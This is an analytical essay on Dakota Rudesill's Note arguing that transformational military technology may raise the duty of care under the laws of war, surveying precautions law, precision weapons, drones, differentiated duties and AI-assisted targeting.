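# Dakota Rudesill's "Precision War and Responsibility": military technology and the duty of care in war

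## Precision weapons and the law before the argument

*Precision War and Responsibility*, an article by Dakota Rudesill in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, argues that transformational military technology may raise the standard of care that militaries owe under the laws of war. These are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. A duty of care here concerns how much effort an attacker must make to avoid harming civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether the laws of war contain such a duty.

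Two developments led to the claim. A 1977 treaty set out what attackers must do to spare civilians, and from the Vietnam War onwards bombs became accurate enough that the crew of a single aircraft could expect to hit a single building.

### The rules on attack

The treaty is Additional Protocol I, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) describes it as the first codification of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. *Too Good to be Legal?* (Dahl, 2004) points out that the United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States directly, but the United States accepts the core targeting rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel, the other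 non-party with a large precision arsenal, takes the same position.

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian lorry is a military objective while enemy troops are riding in it, but not once its owner has it back.

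This rule comes with a ban on indiscriminate attacks. The ban covers weapons that nobody can reliably aim at a military objective, of which the German V-2 rocket is the standard example, and weapons that the attacker could aim but does not. What it requires depends partly on the attacker's equipment. According to Markham and Schmitt, an air force that can hit several separate military targets in a town one at a time must do so, while an air force that cannot may treat the area as one target if the attack passes the other tests. They add that bombing with the accuracy of a Second World War bomber would count as indiscriminate today.

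The proportionality rule bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The test is based on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it goes badly wrong. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, complains that critics often read "excessive" as if it meant "extensive". Extensive civilian harm may be lawful if the advantage is large enough, and even a very precise strike may be unlawful if the advantage is trivial. The rule provides no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage.

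Schmitt thinks better weapons change how people apply this test, but not the legal test itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners ran computer models of weapon, fuse, angle and time of day, and the Secretary of Defense had to approve any strike estimated to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. The law did not require this, and Schmitt explains that the United States did it because it knew its capabilities would expose it to harsher judgment.

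Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, is where equipment bears on the law most directly. It begins with a general obligation to take constant care to spare civilians and then sets out particular steps:

- Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing means (weapons) and methods (tactics), so as to avoid incidental civilian harm and in any event to minimise it.
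- They must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate.
- Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

How much care the Protocol requires depends on the meaning of "feasible". When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it defined the word as what is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances of the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". What is practicable depends partly on the attacker's equipment. A force that can watch a building from a surveillance aircraft for a day before bombing it therefore has to do more than a force with only a pair of binoculars on a distant ridge. Schmitt writes that belligerents bear "different legal burdens of care" according to the precision assets they possess, and he cites the point in the International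 Committee of the Red Cross's official commentary that one side may own a modern reconnaissance device and the other may not.

This is close to Rudesill's thesis but narrower. The standard is still what a reasonable attacker would do in the same situation, and only the conduct needed to meet it changes.

It also has firm limits. States have no obligation to buy precision weapons, even cheap ones that would save many lives. Schmitt allows that there may be a moral duty, but treats the legal question as settled. A force also does not have to use everything it owns. If a satellite could photograph a target, the commander may still weigh how long the picture would take, how much doubt it would remove and who else needs the satellite. A commander who expects fighting in a city next month may save the best bombs for it, which could well spare more civilians than using them now. The commander may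 also consider the risk to the attacking forces, though Schmitt thinks it reasonable to ask troops to accept more risk as the expected civilian harm grows.

If a guided bomb is available, makes military sense and would reduce harm to civilians, however, Schmitt sees no legal basis for withholding it because it is expensive. The combined effect is a little odd, because a state takes on a heavier legal burden by buying the better bomb and can avoid that burden by never buying it.

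The scope of "feasible" is disputed. The Red Cross commentary excludes "military success" from the definition because commanders might use it to excuse neglect of civilians, while the British wording includes military considerations in general terms. The contextual reading remains a mainstream reading. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, also makes obligations depend on the information and resources available at the time.

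### Accuracy and precision

Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Precision is the wider ability to find and identify the right target, strike it accurately and judge the result. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters for any argument that better technology brings heavier obligations, because an attacker can have very accurate weapons and still have little precision.

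The usual example is from Afghanistan, where American aircraft twice bombed warehouses belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross during the campaign that began in 2001. Markham and Schmitt note that the bombs landed exactly where the attackers had aimed them. In an earlier article, Schmitt blames target misidentification and then poor communication among the coalition forces. Some critics argued that the pilots could have avoided the bombing by flying low enough to see the buildings' markings, which would make it partly a question of tactics. On either account, a more accurate bomb would not have prevented the mistake, because the failure under Article 57 was in verifying the target, not in choosing the weapon.

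The standard measure of a weapon's accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of its shots are expected to fall. Markham and Schmitt give a CEP of about 3,300 feet for the B-17, an American heavy bomber of the Second World War. They give a CEP of less than 20 feet, from as far as 15 miles away, for the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit costing around $22,000 that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one.

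A short calculation shows how large that gap is. Assume that misses scatter around the aimpoint in a circular normal distribution, with equal spread in every direction and no systematic bias. The chance that a bomb lands within a distance R is then 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation along each axis. By definition the chance is one half when R equals the CEP, and substituting that in removes σ:

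P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

If R is 100 feet, roughly the size of a large building, then R/CEP for the B-17 is about 0.03 and P is roughly 0.06 percent, or about one hit per 1,600 bombs. For the JDAM, R/CEP is 5, and the chance of a miss is 2 to the power of minus 25, or about one in 33 million.

That last number is not credible, because the formula leaves out faulty kits, wrong coordinates and jamming. The CEP itself is also uncertain. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, cites an Air Force figure of 13 metres for the JDAM with satellite guidance and 30 metres when it falls back on its inertial system. With those values, the chance of landing within 100 feet drops to about 98 percent with satellite guidance and about 51 percent without it. Even without a satellite signal, the guided bomb is hundreds of times more likely than a B-17's bomb to land that close.

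Markham and Schmitt report that B-17s needed about 9,000 bombs from 1,500 aircraft for a high probability of destroying a single point target. With a CEP of 3,300 feet, five or six of those bombs would land within 100 feet of the aimpoint, and some 4,500 would land more than 3,300 feet from it, well over half a mile. In a city, those bombs would fall on the surrounding streets, so a planner in 1944 could not meaningfully choose to hit a factory without also hitting the district around it.

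Laser guidance changed this during the Vietnam War. Gross writes that the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam survived seven years of bombing, during which the United States flew more than 700 sorties and lost 29 aircraft. In 1972 twelve F-4s carrying guided bombs destroyed it. Even so, guided weapons remained the exception for another two decades. Markham and Schmitt report that guided weapons accounted for 8.8 percent of attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, 65 percent in the opening phase of the Afghan campaign in 2001 and 68 percent in Iraq in 2003. Gross attributes the low 1991 figure to the worst Gulf weather in decades, which hampered laser guidance, and to the low price of unguided bombs.

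### The debate over a duty to use guided weapons, 1992–2004

That footage raised the question of whether an air force that can hit a ventilation shaft breaks the law when it drops an unguided bomb instead. Danielle Infeld posed the question in the title of a student note in 1992, and over the next twelve years a small group of writers, several of them military lawyers, examined it. Gross, surveying their work, reports that for the most part they found no duty to use precision weapons in existing law.

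Schmitt has given contradictory accounts of Infeld's own answer. His 2005 article cites her as arguing against a duty, while the article he wrote with Markham eight years later lists her among those who claim one. Gross's survey is more consistent with the earlier reading.

In *Bellum Americanum* (1998), Schmitt expected the gap between military haves and have-nots to widen because not every state can afford precision munitions. He thought this would create "subtle stressors" towards interpreting the law according to the state it applied to, which he called normative relativism. He predicted this pressure but did not claim that stronger militaries already had a duty to take more care. His prediction raised the question of whether they do, which Gabriella Blum and Gross later took up at length.

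During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. It used a higher proportion of guided munitions than in any earlier major conflict, and civilians still died, as Human Rights Watch's *The Nato Air Campaign* documents. The boldest claim was Stuart Belt's argument, in the *Naval Law Review* in 2000, that a customary norm was emerging which required precision munitions in urban areas. The restriction to cities makes his proposal more plausible than a general duty, because that is where inaccurate bombs do most harm to civilians.

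But custom is hard to establish because it requires both extensive, nearly uniform state practice and *opinio juris*, states' belief that the law requires them to act as they do. Schmitt rejected Belt's norm outright. Belt derived the duty from proportionality, but Schmitt also thought any such duty would have to come from the obligation on choice of means in Article 57.

Other writers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Targeting after Kosovo*, Borch (2003) granted that planners choosing between laser-guided and "dumb" bombs must now think harder about collateral damage, but found no legal requirement to use the guided ones, and warned commanders against activists who would reinterpret the law to make their work impossible. Lucas (2003), a US Air Force major, took a middle position in his thesis, *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage*. He argued that the law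 may require a guided weapon in a particular attack, depending on weather, jamming, stocks and whether the force faces a long campaign or a single raid. He thought a general customary rule was unlikely to form because weapons change faster than custom and international law tends to rely on broad principles rather than specific prohibitions.

*Legal and policy constraints on the conduct of aerial precision warfare* (Canestaro, 2004) raises a further difficulty for Belt. Canestaro found that American restraints on bombing had tightened as the technology improved, which could suggest a norm, but he traced them as much to political fear of public reaction to casualties as to respect for the law. He also judged them often stricter than the law required. Restraint adopted for political reasons is weak evidence of *opinio juris*, however consistent it is. Canestaro also considered the restraint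 a disadvantage, since opponents could exploit it.

Christopher Puckett, writing in the *Emory International Law Review* in the same year, found no basis in the treaties for obliging the United States to use only guided munitions. He also raised a practical objection. A laser-guided Hellfire missile steers by a diffuse spot of light reflected from its target. In a crowded city, dust from earlier explosions can scatter the beam, and a glass-fronted building can mirror it. In those conditions, Gross reports from Puckett's article, an unguided cannon on a helicopter may be more accurate. A rule that always required the guided weapon would then put more civilians at risk in the urban setting for which Belt proposed it. Article 57 avoids this problem because its test is which feasible option will do civilians the least harm, whatever the weapon.

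## The argument that technology may raise the standard of care

Dakota Rudesill teaches legislation and national security law at Ohio State University and writes mainly on secrecy, nuclear weapons and legislation. According to Moritz College of Law's *Dakota S. Rudesill, B.A., J.D*, he previously spent nine years working on national security for the US Congress and served in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

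*Precision War and Responsibility* is one of Rudesill's earliest publications. It is a Note, the term American law reviews use for a piece by a student. In his curriculum vitae, Rudesill (2025) dates it to 2007, in volume 32 of the *Yale Journal of International Law*, where he had been executive editor. It came out two years after Schmitt's article on precision attack, when most writers had already rejected a general duty to use guided bombs.

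This account of the Note relies only on its subtitle, "Transformational Military Technology and the Duty of Care Under the Law of War", and the bare claim that such technology may raise the standard of care. No later work describing Rudesill's reasoning has been found. Even Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on how technology affects the duty to verify targets, omits the Note from a long list of journal articles. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of what a defender of the claim would have to show, and Rudesill may have argued it differently. Nothing in the title concerns autonomous weapons or AI, so there is no basis for attributing a view on them to the Note.

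### Sufficient care and feasible care

"Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, and Dill (2019), in *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?*, gives it a strict meaning. An attacker with this duty must take whatever steps a reasonable observer would think sufficient to make sure the target is a military objective. If no available steps are sufficient, the attacker must hold fire.

Article 57 requires feasible steps, which may not be sufficient. Dill argues that if a unit has done everything practicable to identify a target and still has serious doubts, Article 57 itself does not forbid the attack, because it sets no minimum level of knowledge. She does find a duty of care towards people, but it depends on a separate article that requires attackers to treat anyone of doubtful status as a civilian. She finds no such duty towards objects, although the Protocol has a narrower presumption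 for places such as homes and schools.

This distinction matters for Rudesill's thesis because better technology affects the two standards differently. Rich and poor forces need the same degree of certainty, which a drone only makes easier to reach, but better equipment makes more precautions feasible. A strict duty of care would restrict the badly equipped force most, since it would have to hold fire more often. So the claim that technology raises the standard of care makes most sense as a claim about feasible precautions, even though the subtitle uses the term "duty of care".

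### The inference

On that understanding, the thesis needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions.
2. New sensors, networks and guided weapons make more precautions feasible.
3. The law therefore requires more precautions of the forces that have them.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If an attacker must choose whichever feasible option endangers civilians least, then adding options can lower the harm the rule permits but cannot raise it. The first premise is also safe, since even states that have not joined the Protocol accept the core of Article 57 as customary law. Most of the difficulty lies in what "feasible" and "have" mean.

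The best support for the second premise comes from *Law and War in the Virtual Era* (2009) by Beard, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense. One of his cases is a NATO air attack on a convoy near Djakovica, Kosovo, on 14 April 1999, which killed at least 70 refugees. The aircrews had mistaken tractors and other civilian vehicles for military ones. They were flying high to stay above Yugoslav air defences. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found nothing unlawful in flying at that height, but conceded that the crews could have benefited from viewing the convoy from a lower altitude early on.

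In 1999, flying lower for a better look would have put a crew in danger, which gave NATO a reason to call it infeasible. A drone can fly lower with nobody aboard and stay for hours. Beard concludes that drones take away an excuse states had long relied on. The case fits the reconstructed argument well because the equipment changes while the rule stays the same.

However, more sensors do not always improve identification. Marchant traces several mistaken strikes, directly or indirectly, to apparent over-reliance on advanced technology. A commander who trusts a phone's location data too readily may check less than one who knows the intelligence is poor. The second premise therefore holds for what a force could do with its equipment, but less reliably for what it will do.

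The step to the conclusion is weaker, because a force can own a drone that the commander of a particular attack cannot use. Dill reports that lawyers dispute whether attackers must use every capability available to them to verify a target, and whether a state must acquire some minimum of surveillance equipment. The second dispute is a little surprising, because Schmitt treats the parallel question about buying precision weapons as settled, and an obligation to see what one is bombing may be easier to defend than an obligation to buy a particular bomb.

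The Kosovo committee's report supports both sides of this argument. The committee said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means of identifying targets, but it also allowed commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use. Beard thinks that discretion has shrunk since then. American strategy after 2001 called for "persistent surveillance", the continuous observation of many places at once, and the military gave every level of command access to the results. A commander who already has the images can hardly argue that checking them was impracticable.

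### Three meanings of "raise"

Someone who accepts all this could still mean quite different things by a higher standard of care.

In its most modest sense, which Schmitt accepts, the claim that technology raises the standard of care means that the rule stays fixed while its application becomes stricter. Similarly, a hospital that buys a scanner can be negligent for failing to use it without any change in the law of negligence. Beard's argument about drones is mostly of this kind. This version of the claim is the easiest to defend because it requires no new treaty or custom. It is also the least dramatic, since a state that loses its drones returns to the lighter burden.

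The claim can also mean, more boldly, that custom has changed the rule itself, or is changing it. Marchant compares the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany and argues that technology has produced a tighter standard for verifying targets over two decades. She says that it has arguably not become a clear standard that every state can meet. Part of the problem is that states classify much of how they choose and check targets, and custom can hardly develop from practice that other states never see. Marchant wants more transparency partly for that reason.

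Beard, like most earlier writers, finds no duty to use guided weapons, and adds that the question is largely moot because states that own guided bombs usually prefer them for their cost, policy and military advantages. That preference makes a customary rule requiring their use harder to prove. If an air force would use guided bombs anyway, its use of them is very weak evidence that it feels legally bound to do so.

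Jensen (2014), in *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that lawyers should anticipate new weapons and adapt the law before armies use them, instead of reacting afterwards as they usually have. He thinks the existing rules will be adequate for most future conflicts but not all of them. Because he is arguing for changes to the rules, his paper is not evidence that states have already made them.

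The third possibility is that only moral and political expectations rise. Beard cites a *New York Times* editorial from March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, which warned that constant boasting about surgical accuracy leads people to expect every bomb to hit its target and causes outrage when one does not. Such expectations can go well beyond what the law demands or the weapons can deliver, but they still affect what armies do. They influenced the American approval rules for high-casualty strikes in Iraq, for example.

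Rudesill's subtitle refers to a duty "under the law of war", so rising expectations alone would not establish his thesis. The word "may" leaves open whether the rule itself is changing or only its application is becoming stricter. If only the application is becoming stricter, "may" means that the burden rises in attacks where the equipment is available, works and can be used in time. If the rule is changing, "may" is closer to a forecast about how states will behave and explain their behaviour. It also leaves open whether the higher standard would bind every force or only the well-equipped ones, and whether it would cover the choice of weapon, the checking of targets or both. A claim this flexible is hard to refute, and it gives a commander little guidance until those details are settled.

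### An invented case

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy rocket launcher parked in a town. The launcher is clearly a military objective. An unguided bomb would kill an expected 10 civilians, and a guided bomb an expected 2. The commander could instead have a drone watch the street for an hour, wait for people to move away, and then use the guided bomb. This would reduce expected deaths to 0.5, but there is a 20 percent chance that the launcher drives off first. Assume that either bomb would certainly destroy the launcher, that nobody needs the guided bomb more elsewhere, and that the launcher is so dangerous that even 10 civilian deaths would not be excessive.

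If the rule is fixed and only its application becomes stricter, the commander may not use the unguided bomb. An unguided attack would pass the proportionality test, but using the guided bomb is a feasible precaution that saves an expected eight lives without any military disadvantage. An enemy with no guided bombs could lawfully make the same attack with an unguided one and kill five times as many people. Results like this lead critics to object that the law should apply equally to both sides.

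The hour of surveillance is much harder to judge. It prevents another 1.5 expected deaths but reduces the chance of destroying the launcher by a fifth. Dill notes that lawyers have not settled whether a precaution remains feasible if it only somewhat reduces the chance of success. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that a 25 percent reduction makes a precaution infeasible. The commander would then have to wait, but could strike at once if the threshold were 10 percent. No treaty gives a number. NATO's definition of "feasible", which Beard quotes, includes circumstances "relevant to the success of military operations", which helps a commander who wants to strike now.

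Striking immediately adds 1.5 expected civilian deaths and avoids a 0.2 chance that the launcher escapes, so it makes sense only if destroying the launcher is worth more than 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 civilian deaths. A commander who sincerely believes that it is worth 10 can therefore defend the immediate strike. But this calculation assumes that a launcher that escapes cannot be destroyed later. If the commander could find it again the next day and destroy it with a guided bomb, again with 2 expected deaths, waiting would lead to 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 expected deaths, still fewer than half as many as striking now. If the launcher would instead fire on a city that evening, the case for waiting is much weaker. The law does not use an exchange rate like this one, but a commander deciding what is practicable has to consider the same facts.

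If the rule itself has changed, the commander's duty depends on what the new rule requires. Belt's proposed norm on precision weapons in urban areas would require the commander to use the guided bomb, but existing law already requires that on these facts. The norm would make a difference if the commander were saving that bomb for a battle next month, because a firm rule would not allow that excuse. A new rule requiring a period of observation before any strike in a town would go further and require the commander to wait the hour, whatever the risk of escape. To establish that rule, an advocate would need to show that states with drones generally wait, and that they do so because they think the law obliges them. It would not be enough that they wait only because of rules of engagement, the instructions that a military gives its own forces.

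If expectations have risen but the legal standard has not, the surveillance remains legally optional unless Article 57 already requires it. The commander might still choose it, knowing that two deaths will look avoidable once the public learns that a drone was available. Critics could reasonably condemn an immediate strike, but that would not make it unlawful.

All of these standards apply to one attack at a time and do not limit how many attacks a force carries out. In this example, five strikes with guided bombs would kill as many civilians, on average, as one with an unguided bomb. Beard acknowledges that drones greatly expand the list of targets a military can effectively strike, including individual members of armed groups. A force could therefore take more care in every attack than its predecessors did and still kill more civilians over a campaign.

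## Whether stronger militaries owe more care

In the invented case, a commander with guided bombs had to spare eight civilians whom an enemy without such bombs could lawfully have killed. That difference comes from applying the same rule to two unequal forces. A capability-linked duty, which demands more of more capable militaries, could go much further. It might oblige rich states to buy better weapons, expose their own soldiers to more danger, or accept a lower limit on civilian deaths.

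No direct reply to Rudesill's Note has been found, though one may exist. The works discussed here address the question it raised without responding to it. Blum's *On a Differential Law of War* (2011) examines that question without citing the Note, and Gross omits the Note from a footnote on earlier writers who considered a duty to use precision weapons.

### One law for both sides

Anyone who proposes tying a duty to military capability must address the principle of equal application, under which the laws of war bind all sides in the same way. Blum traces it to Hugo Grotius and Alberico Gentili, early modern jurists who held that some rules of warfare bind a side whether or not its cause is just. Today the same obligations apply to aggressor and defender, and to a superpower and the rebels it is fighting. One side's violations do not release the other from its duties.

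Equal rules can impose very unequal burdens. The laws of war allow an air force to bomb military targets but forbid the people it is targeting to hide among civilians. A group without air defences that obeys this rule may have no practical way to fight, and Blum thinks this is a large part of why such groups break it. She compares the laws of war to the rules of boxing, which assume opponents of equal weight. She also accepts that the strong would face even fewer constraints without law. But if formally equal rules already favour one side, an appeal to equality is not enough to show that different duties would be unfair.

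There are a few exceptions to the law's equal treatment of states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favours the powerful by reserving nuclear weapons for five states. The Third Geneva Convention has the opposite effect. It requires a captor to house prisoners of war as well as it houses its own troops in the same area, so a rich army usually owes its prisoners better quarters than a poor one does. The wording is the same for every state, but what it requires varies, much as with "feasible" precautions in Article 57.

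### The comparison with trade and climate law

Environmental and trade treaties openly link duties to capabilities, under the label "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, gave qualifying developing countries ten extra years to comply. Blum points out that asking whether the United States should give precise weapons to its enemies sounds absurd, but much less so if "green technology" replaces "precise weapons". She asks whether the reasons behind those treaties also hold in war.

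Rudesill describes three ways in which the duties of stronger and weaker militaries could differ. States could write different rules for each, such as a ban on air attacks against an enemy with no air defences. They could keep one set of rules but prosecute the stronger side more readily. Or they could keep one standard and interpret it according to what each side can do. Rudesill thinks the last is by far the most likely politically, because words like "feasible" and "excessive" already leave room for it.

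This is also the closest to Rudesill's claim, but Blum considers versions that go well beyond the choice of bomb. In these, the number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive might be lower for a rich country, or keeping a soldier alive might count as a greater military advantage for the weaker side. Existing law gives little support to either idea. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol does not mention even a duty to acquire better detection equipment, and several states have expressly denied that any such duty exists.

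The public and the press may already hold stronger militaries to a higher standard, but courts have been less willing to do so. When insurgents bombed the United Nations and Red Cross headquarters in Baghdad in 2003, much of the anger fell on the United States for failing to protect them, although the UN Secretary-General had earlier declined American protection for the UN compound. Blum reports that by 2011 every attempt to try American or Israeli officials under universal jurisdiction, which lets a state prosecute grave crimes committed anywhere, had failed. By then, Belgium had convicted several Rwandans.

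### Whether civilians would be safer

The simplest argument for linking duties to capability is that a rich force can protect civilians with a smaller share of its resources, so asking more of it should save lives. Blum doubts that this follows. A state that breaks a climate agreement also suffers from the warming, and its treaty partners can use their other dealings with it to put pressure on it. An armed group usually has no such dealings with its enemy, and harming that enemy is part of how it hopes to win. New limits on one side may therefore change how the other side fights.

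If the law banned air attacks on enemies without air defences, the weaker side would have less need to hide among civilians. But the stronger side would have to send ground troops instead, and the weaker side would have a better chance of killing them by hiding among civilians. Whether it did so would depend largely on its relationship with the local population. Civilian deaths may bring it sympathy abroad, but too many may turn its own people against it.

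Blum also considers lowering the standard for weaker forces. She imagines a force that kills six civilians for every enemy soldier and makes no serious effort to do better. If the law allowed four, the force might take some care in order to comply. For every 10 soldiers killed, 40 civilians would then die instead of 60. But if the force also felt freer to attack and killed 15 soldiers instead of 10, 60 civilians would still die. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

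Similar doubts apply to the decision to go to war. Heavier duties might make powerful states slower to start wars, but they might also encourage weaker enemies to start them, or deter a powerful state from intervening to stop a massacre. One possible remedy is to make the strong side owe the extra duties only while the weaker side meets its own, lighter obligations, though the strong side would owe basic protections regardless. This would give the weaker side a reason to comply only if it wanted fewer civilians to die, so it would not motivate a group that treats civilian suffering as a strategic asset.

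She concludes that the overall effect on civilian welfare is indeterminate, but she thinks a duty to buy precision weapons or give humanitarian aid might well do some good, whereas a duty to risk more soldiers is easier for the enemy to exploit. In the invented case, for example, the guided bomb reduced expected deaths from 10 to 2. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of people nearby, the enemy would have to put five times as many civilians near each target to cancel the benefit. A duty to send in soldiers instead would give the enemy new targets. Rudesill's focus on technology therefore avoids one of the more serious objections to asking more of stronger militaries.

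Arguments from fairness support a similar conclusion. A supporter of redistribution might say that rich countries should carry more of the burden of protecting civilians, as they do with emissions. Blum found that philosophers of global justice had rarely asked what a country owes to its enemies. The laws of war treat enemy civilians as innocent, so nobody may attack them deliberately, but this does not by itself entitle them to their enemy's help. A duty to invest in precision is among the easier ones to defend on grounds of fairness. Food aid may free the enemy government's money for weapons, and riskier tactics endanger soldiers to protect foreign civilians. Guided bombs do neither, although they take money from other military spending.

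### A duty to use drones

Gross builds on this analysis and reaches a firmer conclusion. He finds no treaty that deals specifically with drones in armed conflict, and too little consistent state practice to create a customary duty to use them. But he argues that lawyers can derive from existing principles, chiefly the duty to take precautions, a duty to use drones when they would spare civilians better than the alternatives.

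The duty could not be the same for every state. Estimates published in 2013 suggested that between 75 and 87 countries had drone technology, but only 26 had systems that were armed or of a type that had been armed before. A universal duty would stop the rest from fighting, even in self-defence, or more probably lead them to break the law. Gross therefore ties the duty to capability and wants lawyers to work out its limits case by case. He admits that a duty this loosely defined is unlikely to support criminal prosecutions at first, but he expects state practice, reports by monitoring organisations and claims against states to make it clearer.

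Gross's argument relies on drones being better for civilians, and the casualty figures he cites are weak evidence for that. The New America Foundation, an American think tank, published one count of 28 civilian deaths from the CIA's campaign in Pakistan in 2008 and another of 175. Even an agreed figure would not show how many people a manned aircraft or a ground raid would have killed instead. Gross can answer that he is defending drones in active combat zones, where the comparison is with other weapons, and that the case-by-case approach allows for situations in which a drone is the worse choice. This is a fair reply, but it leaves only a duty to use whichever available weapon endangers civilians least, which Article 57 already contains.

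He also asks what happens when a force that owns drones cannot use them because the enemy is jamming the signal or it has too few crews. Crew shortages are more common than they might seem. By one account he cites, a Predator or Reaper drone needs about 30 people to operate it and another 80 to analyse what it collects. Gross leaves open whether the attacker must then call off the strike. The word "feasible" suggests that the attacker need not. A jammed drone is not a practicable option, so the commander may use another weapon, provided the attack still passes the other tests.

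### States that do not buy, and states that do not share

A state that can afford drones but chooses not to buy them is a harder case. It might object to them on principle, want to keep military spending low or simply not expect a war. Gross asks whether these reasons should matter but does not settle the question. Considering them would require a tribunal to judge a state's motives and budget, while ignoring them would put a state with sincere objections in the same position as one trying to escape the duty.

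Gross worries that some states would try to escape the duty of care by moving money from drones into other weapons. This seems unlikely to happen often, because a state would have to give up the military advantages of drones to avoid a duty that is fairly easy to meet once it owns them. A military's incentive to limit its responsibility by going without equipment is probably more serious when the equipment mainly benefits civilians, as a better system for estimating how many people are inside a building would.

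A duty to buy would remove this incentive, but it would be difficult to enforce. Blum notes that it is hard to hold any individual criminally liable for a country's failure to procure a weapon, so enforcement would be left to diplomacy and public pressure. The case for changing the law to include such a duty is strongest where the equipment is cheap. Markham and Schmitt think that guidance kits for ordinary bombs have made basic precision strikes possible for less advanced militaries. A poor state may therefore have less of an excuse than the usual contrast between rich and poor forces implies.

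If drones make war more humane, the same logic might require states that have them to share them, as Gross also observes. The comparison with green technology fails here because an accurate weapon, unlike a cleaner power station, can help the recipient attack the supplier. Sharing the locations of hospitals and schools would protect civilians with much less risk to the donor.

### Carelessness in intelligence

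As guided bombs spread, militaries may differ more in what they know than in how accurately they can strike, since accuracy is only one part of precision. Markham and Schmitt expect advances in precision to shape the law, and they link the growth of precision attack partly to changing international expectations about civilian harm. But they observe that air forces fighting insurgents usually keep that harm far below what the law would allow, largely because the campaign depends on protecting the population. This restraint is therefore no better evidence of a legal duty than the political restraint Canestaro described.

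Dill's strict duty of care sets the same threshold for everyone, so it does not demand more of stronger militaries. Lubin (2022), in *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency*, instead proposes a duty based on negligence. A state would have to compensate civilians harmed by intelligence failures that a reasonable agency would have avoided.

The proposal addresses a gap in Article 57, which places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Those words may not cover an analyst who put a building on a target list months earlier. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it limited these duties to commanders at battalion or group level and above. Lubin finds plenty of law on how states may collect intelligence, including a ban on torturing prisoners for it, but very little on how they must analyse and verify it.

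In March 2017, American aircraft targeting a meeting of militants near al-Jinah in Syria bombed a mosque complex and killed 38 people. Some members of the intelligence team knew that the site was religious, but that information never reached the no-strike list or the officer who authorised the attack. A better drone would not have helped, because the Americans already had the information they needed. One general called the episode a "preventable error", but the US military concluded that the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission of inquiry disputed that finding.

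Lubin excludes mistakes that result from a shortage of money, staff or sources, so a poor state would not be liable for lacking satellites. To that extent the duty is linked to capability, but many failures have little to do with resources. Lubin applies the standard to three historical cases, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which he attributes to insufficient intelligence and to errors in processing, analysing and verifying it. An embassy's address is not secret, and a much poorer alliance could presumably have checked it.

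States may object that liability would make it harder to fight legitimate wars. Lubin replies that many intelligence agencies already follow most of the practices he has in mind, so making them binding would not be a great burden. The main change would be for victims, who now depend on voluntary and irregular payments. Liability would still change the law substantially, because under the US Law of War Manual, poor military judgement, including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions.

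The exemption for limited capacity also brings back the problem Gross identified, because a state could underfund its checking of targets and then blame the resulting errors on a lack of staff. An arbitration between Eritrea and Ethiopia suggests a limit to that excuse. Lubin cites its ruling on an Eritrean bombardment carried out by "utterly inexperienced" pilots and ground crew without adequate preparation. The arbitrators treated the inexperience as evidence of a "lack of essential care", even though Eritrea was not a strong military power.

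## Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

The arguments about AI below come from other writers, though the phrase "transformational military technology" in Rudesill's subtitle could easily cover AI. These arguments concern autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting, which raise different problems.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Many are fairly ordinary. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) includes missiles that home in on radar signals and the guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. A decision-support system is software, often using AI, that helps people find, rank or assess targets but does not itself attack. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military runs on software from the American company Palantir.

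People who use an autonomous weapon have to do most of their checking before launch. They can still check every target when they use a decision-support system, but there is a danger that they will stop doing so.

### Whether a military must use AI that can detect civilians

If the commander of an attack has software that spots people in drone footage more reliably than a tired analyst does, and has time to run it, running it is a feasible precaution under Article 57. The usual excuses are weaker here than they were for guided bombs, because running software does not use up a supply that could be saved for a later battle. Sensors, computing power and analysts may still be scarce.

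Responsibility is harder to assign when the military owns the software but the unit does not have it. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023), argues that the state may then be at fault even if the commander is not. His example is a unit that lacks high-resolution video because of poor supply management, which the planners of an attack cannot fix. A planner who relies on lower-resolution video breaks no rule unless a reasonable commander would find it too unclear to tell combatants from civilians.

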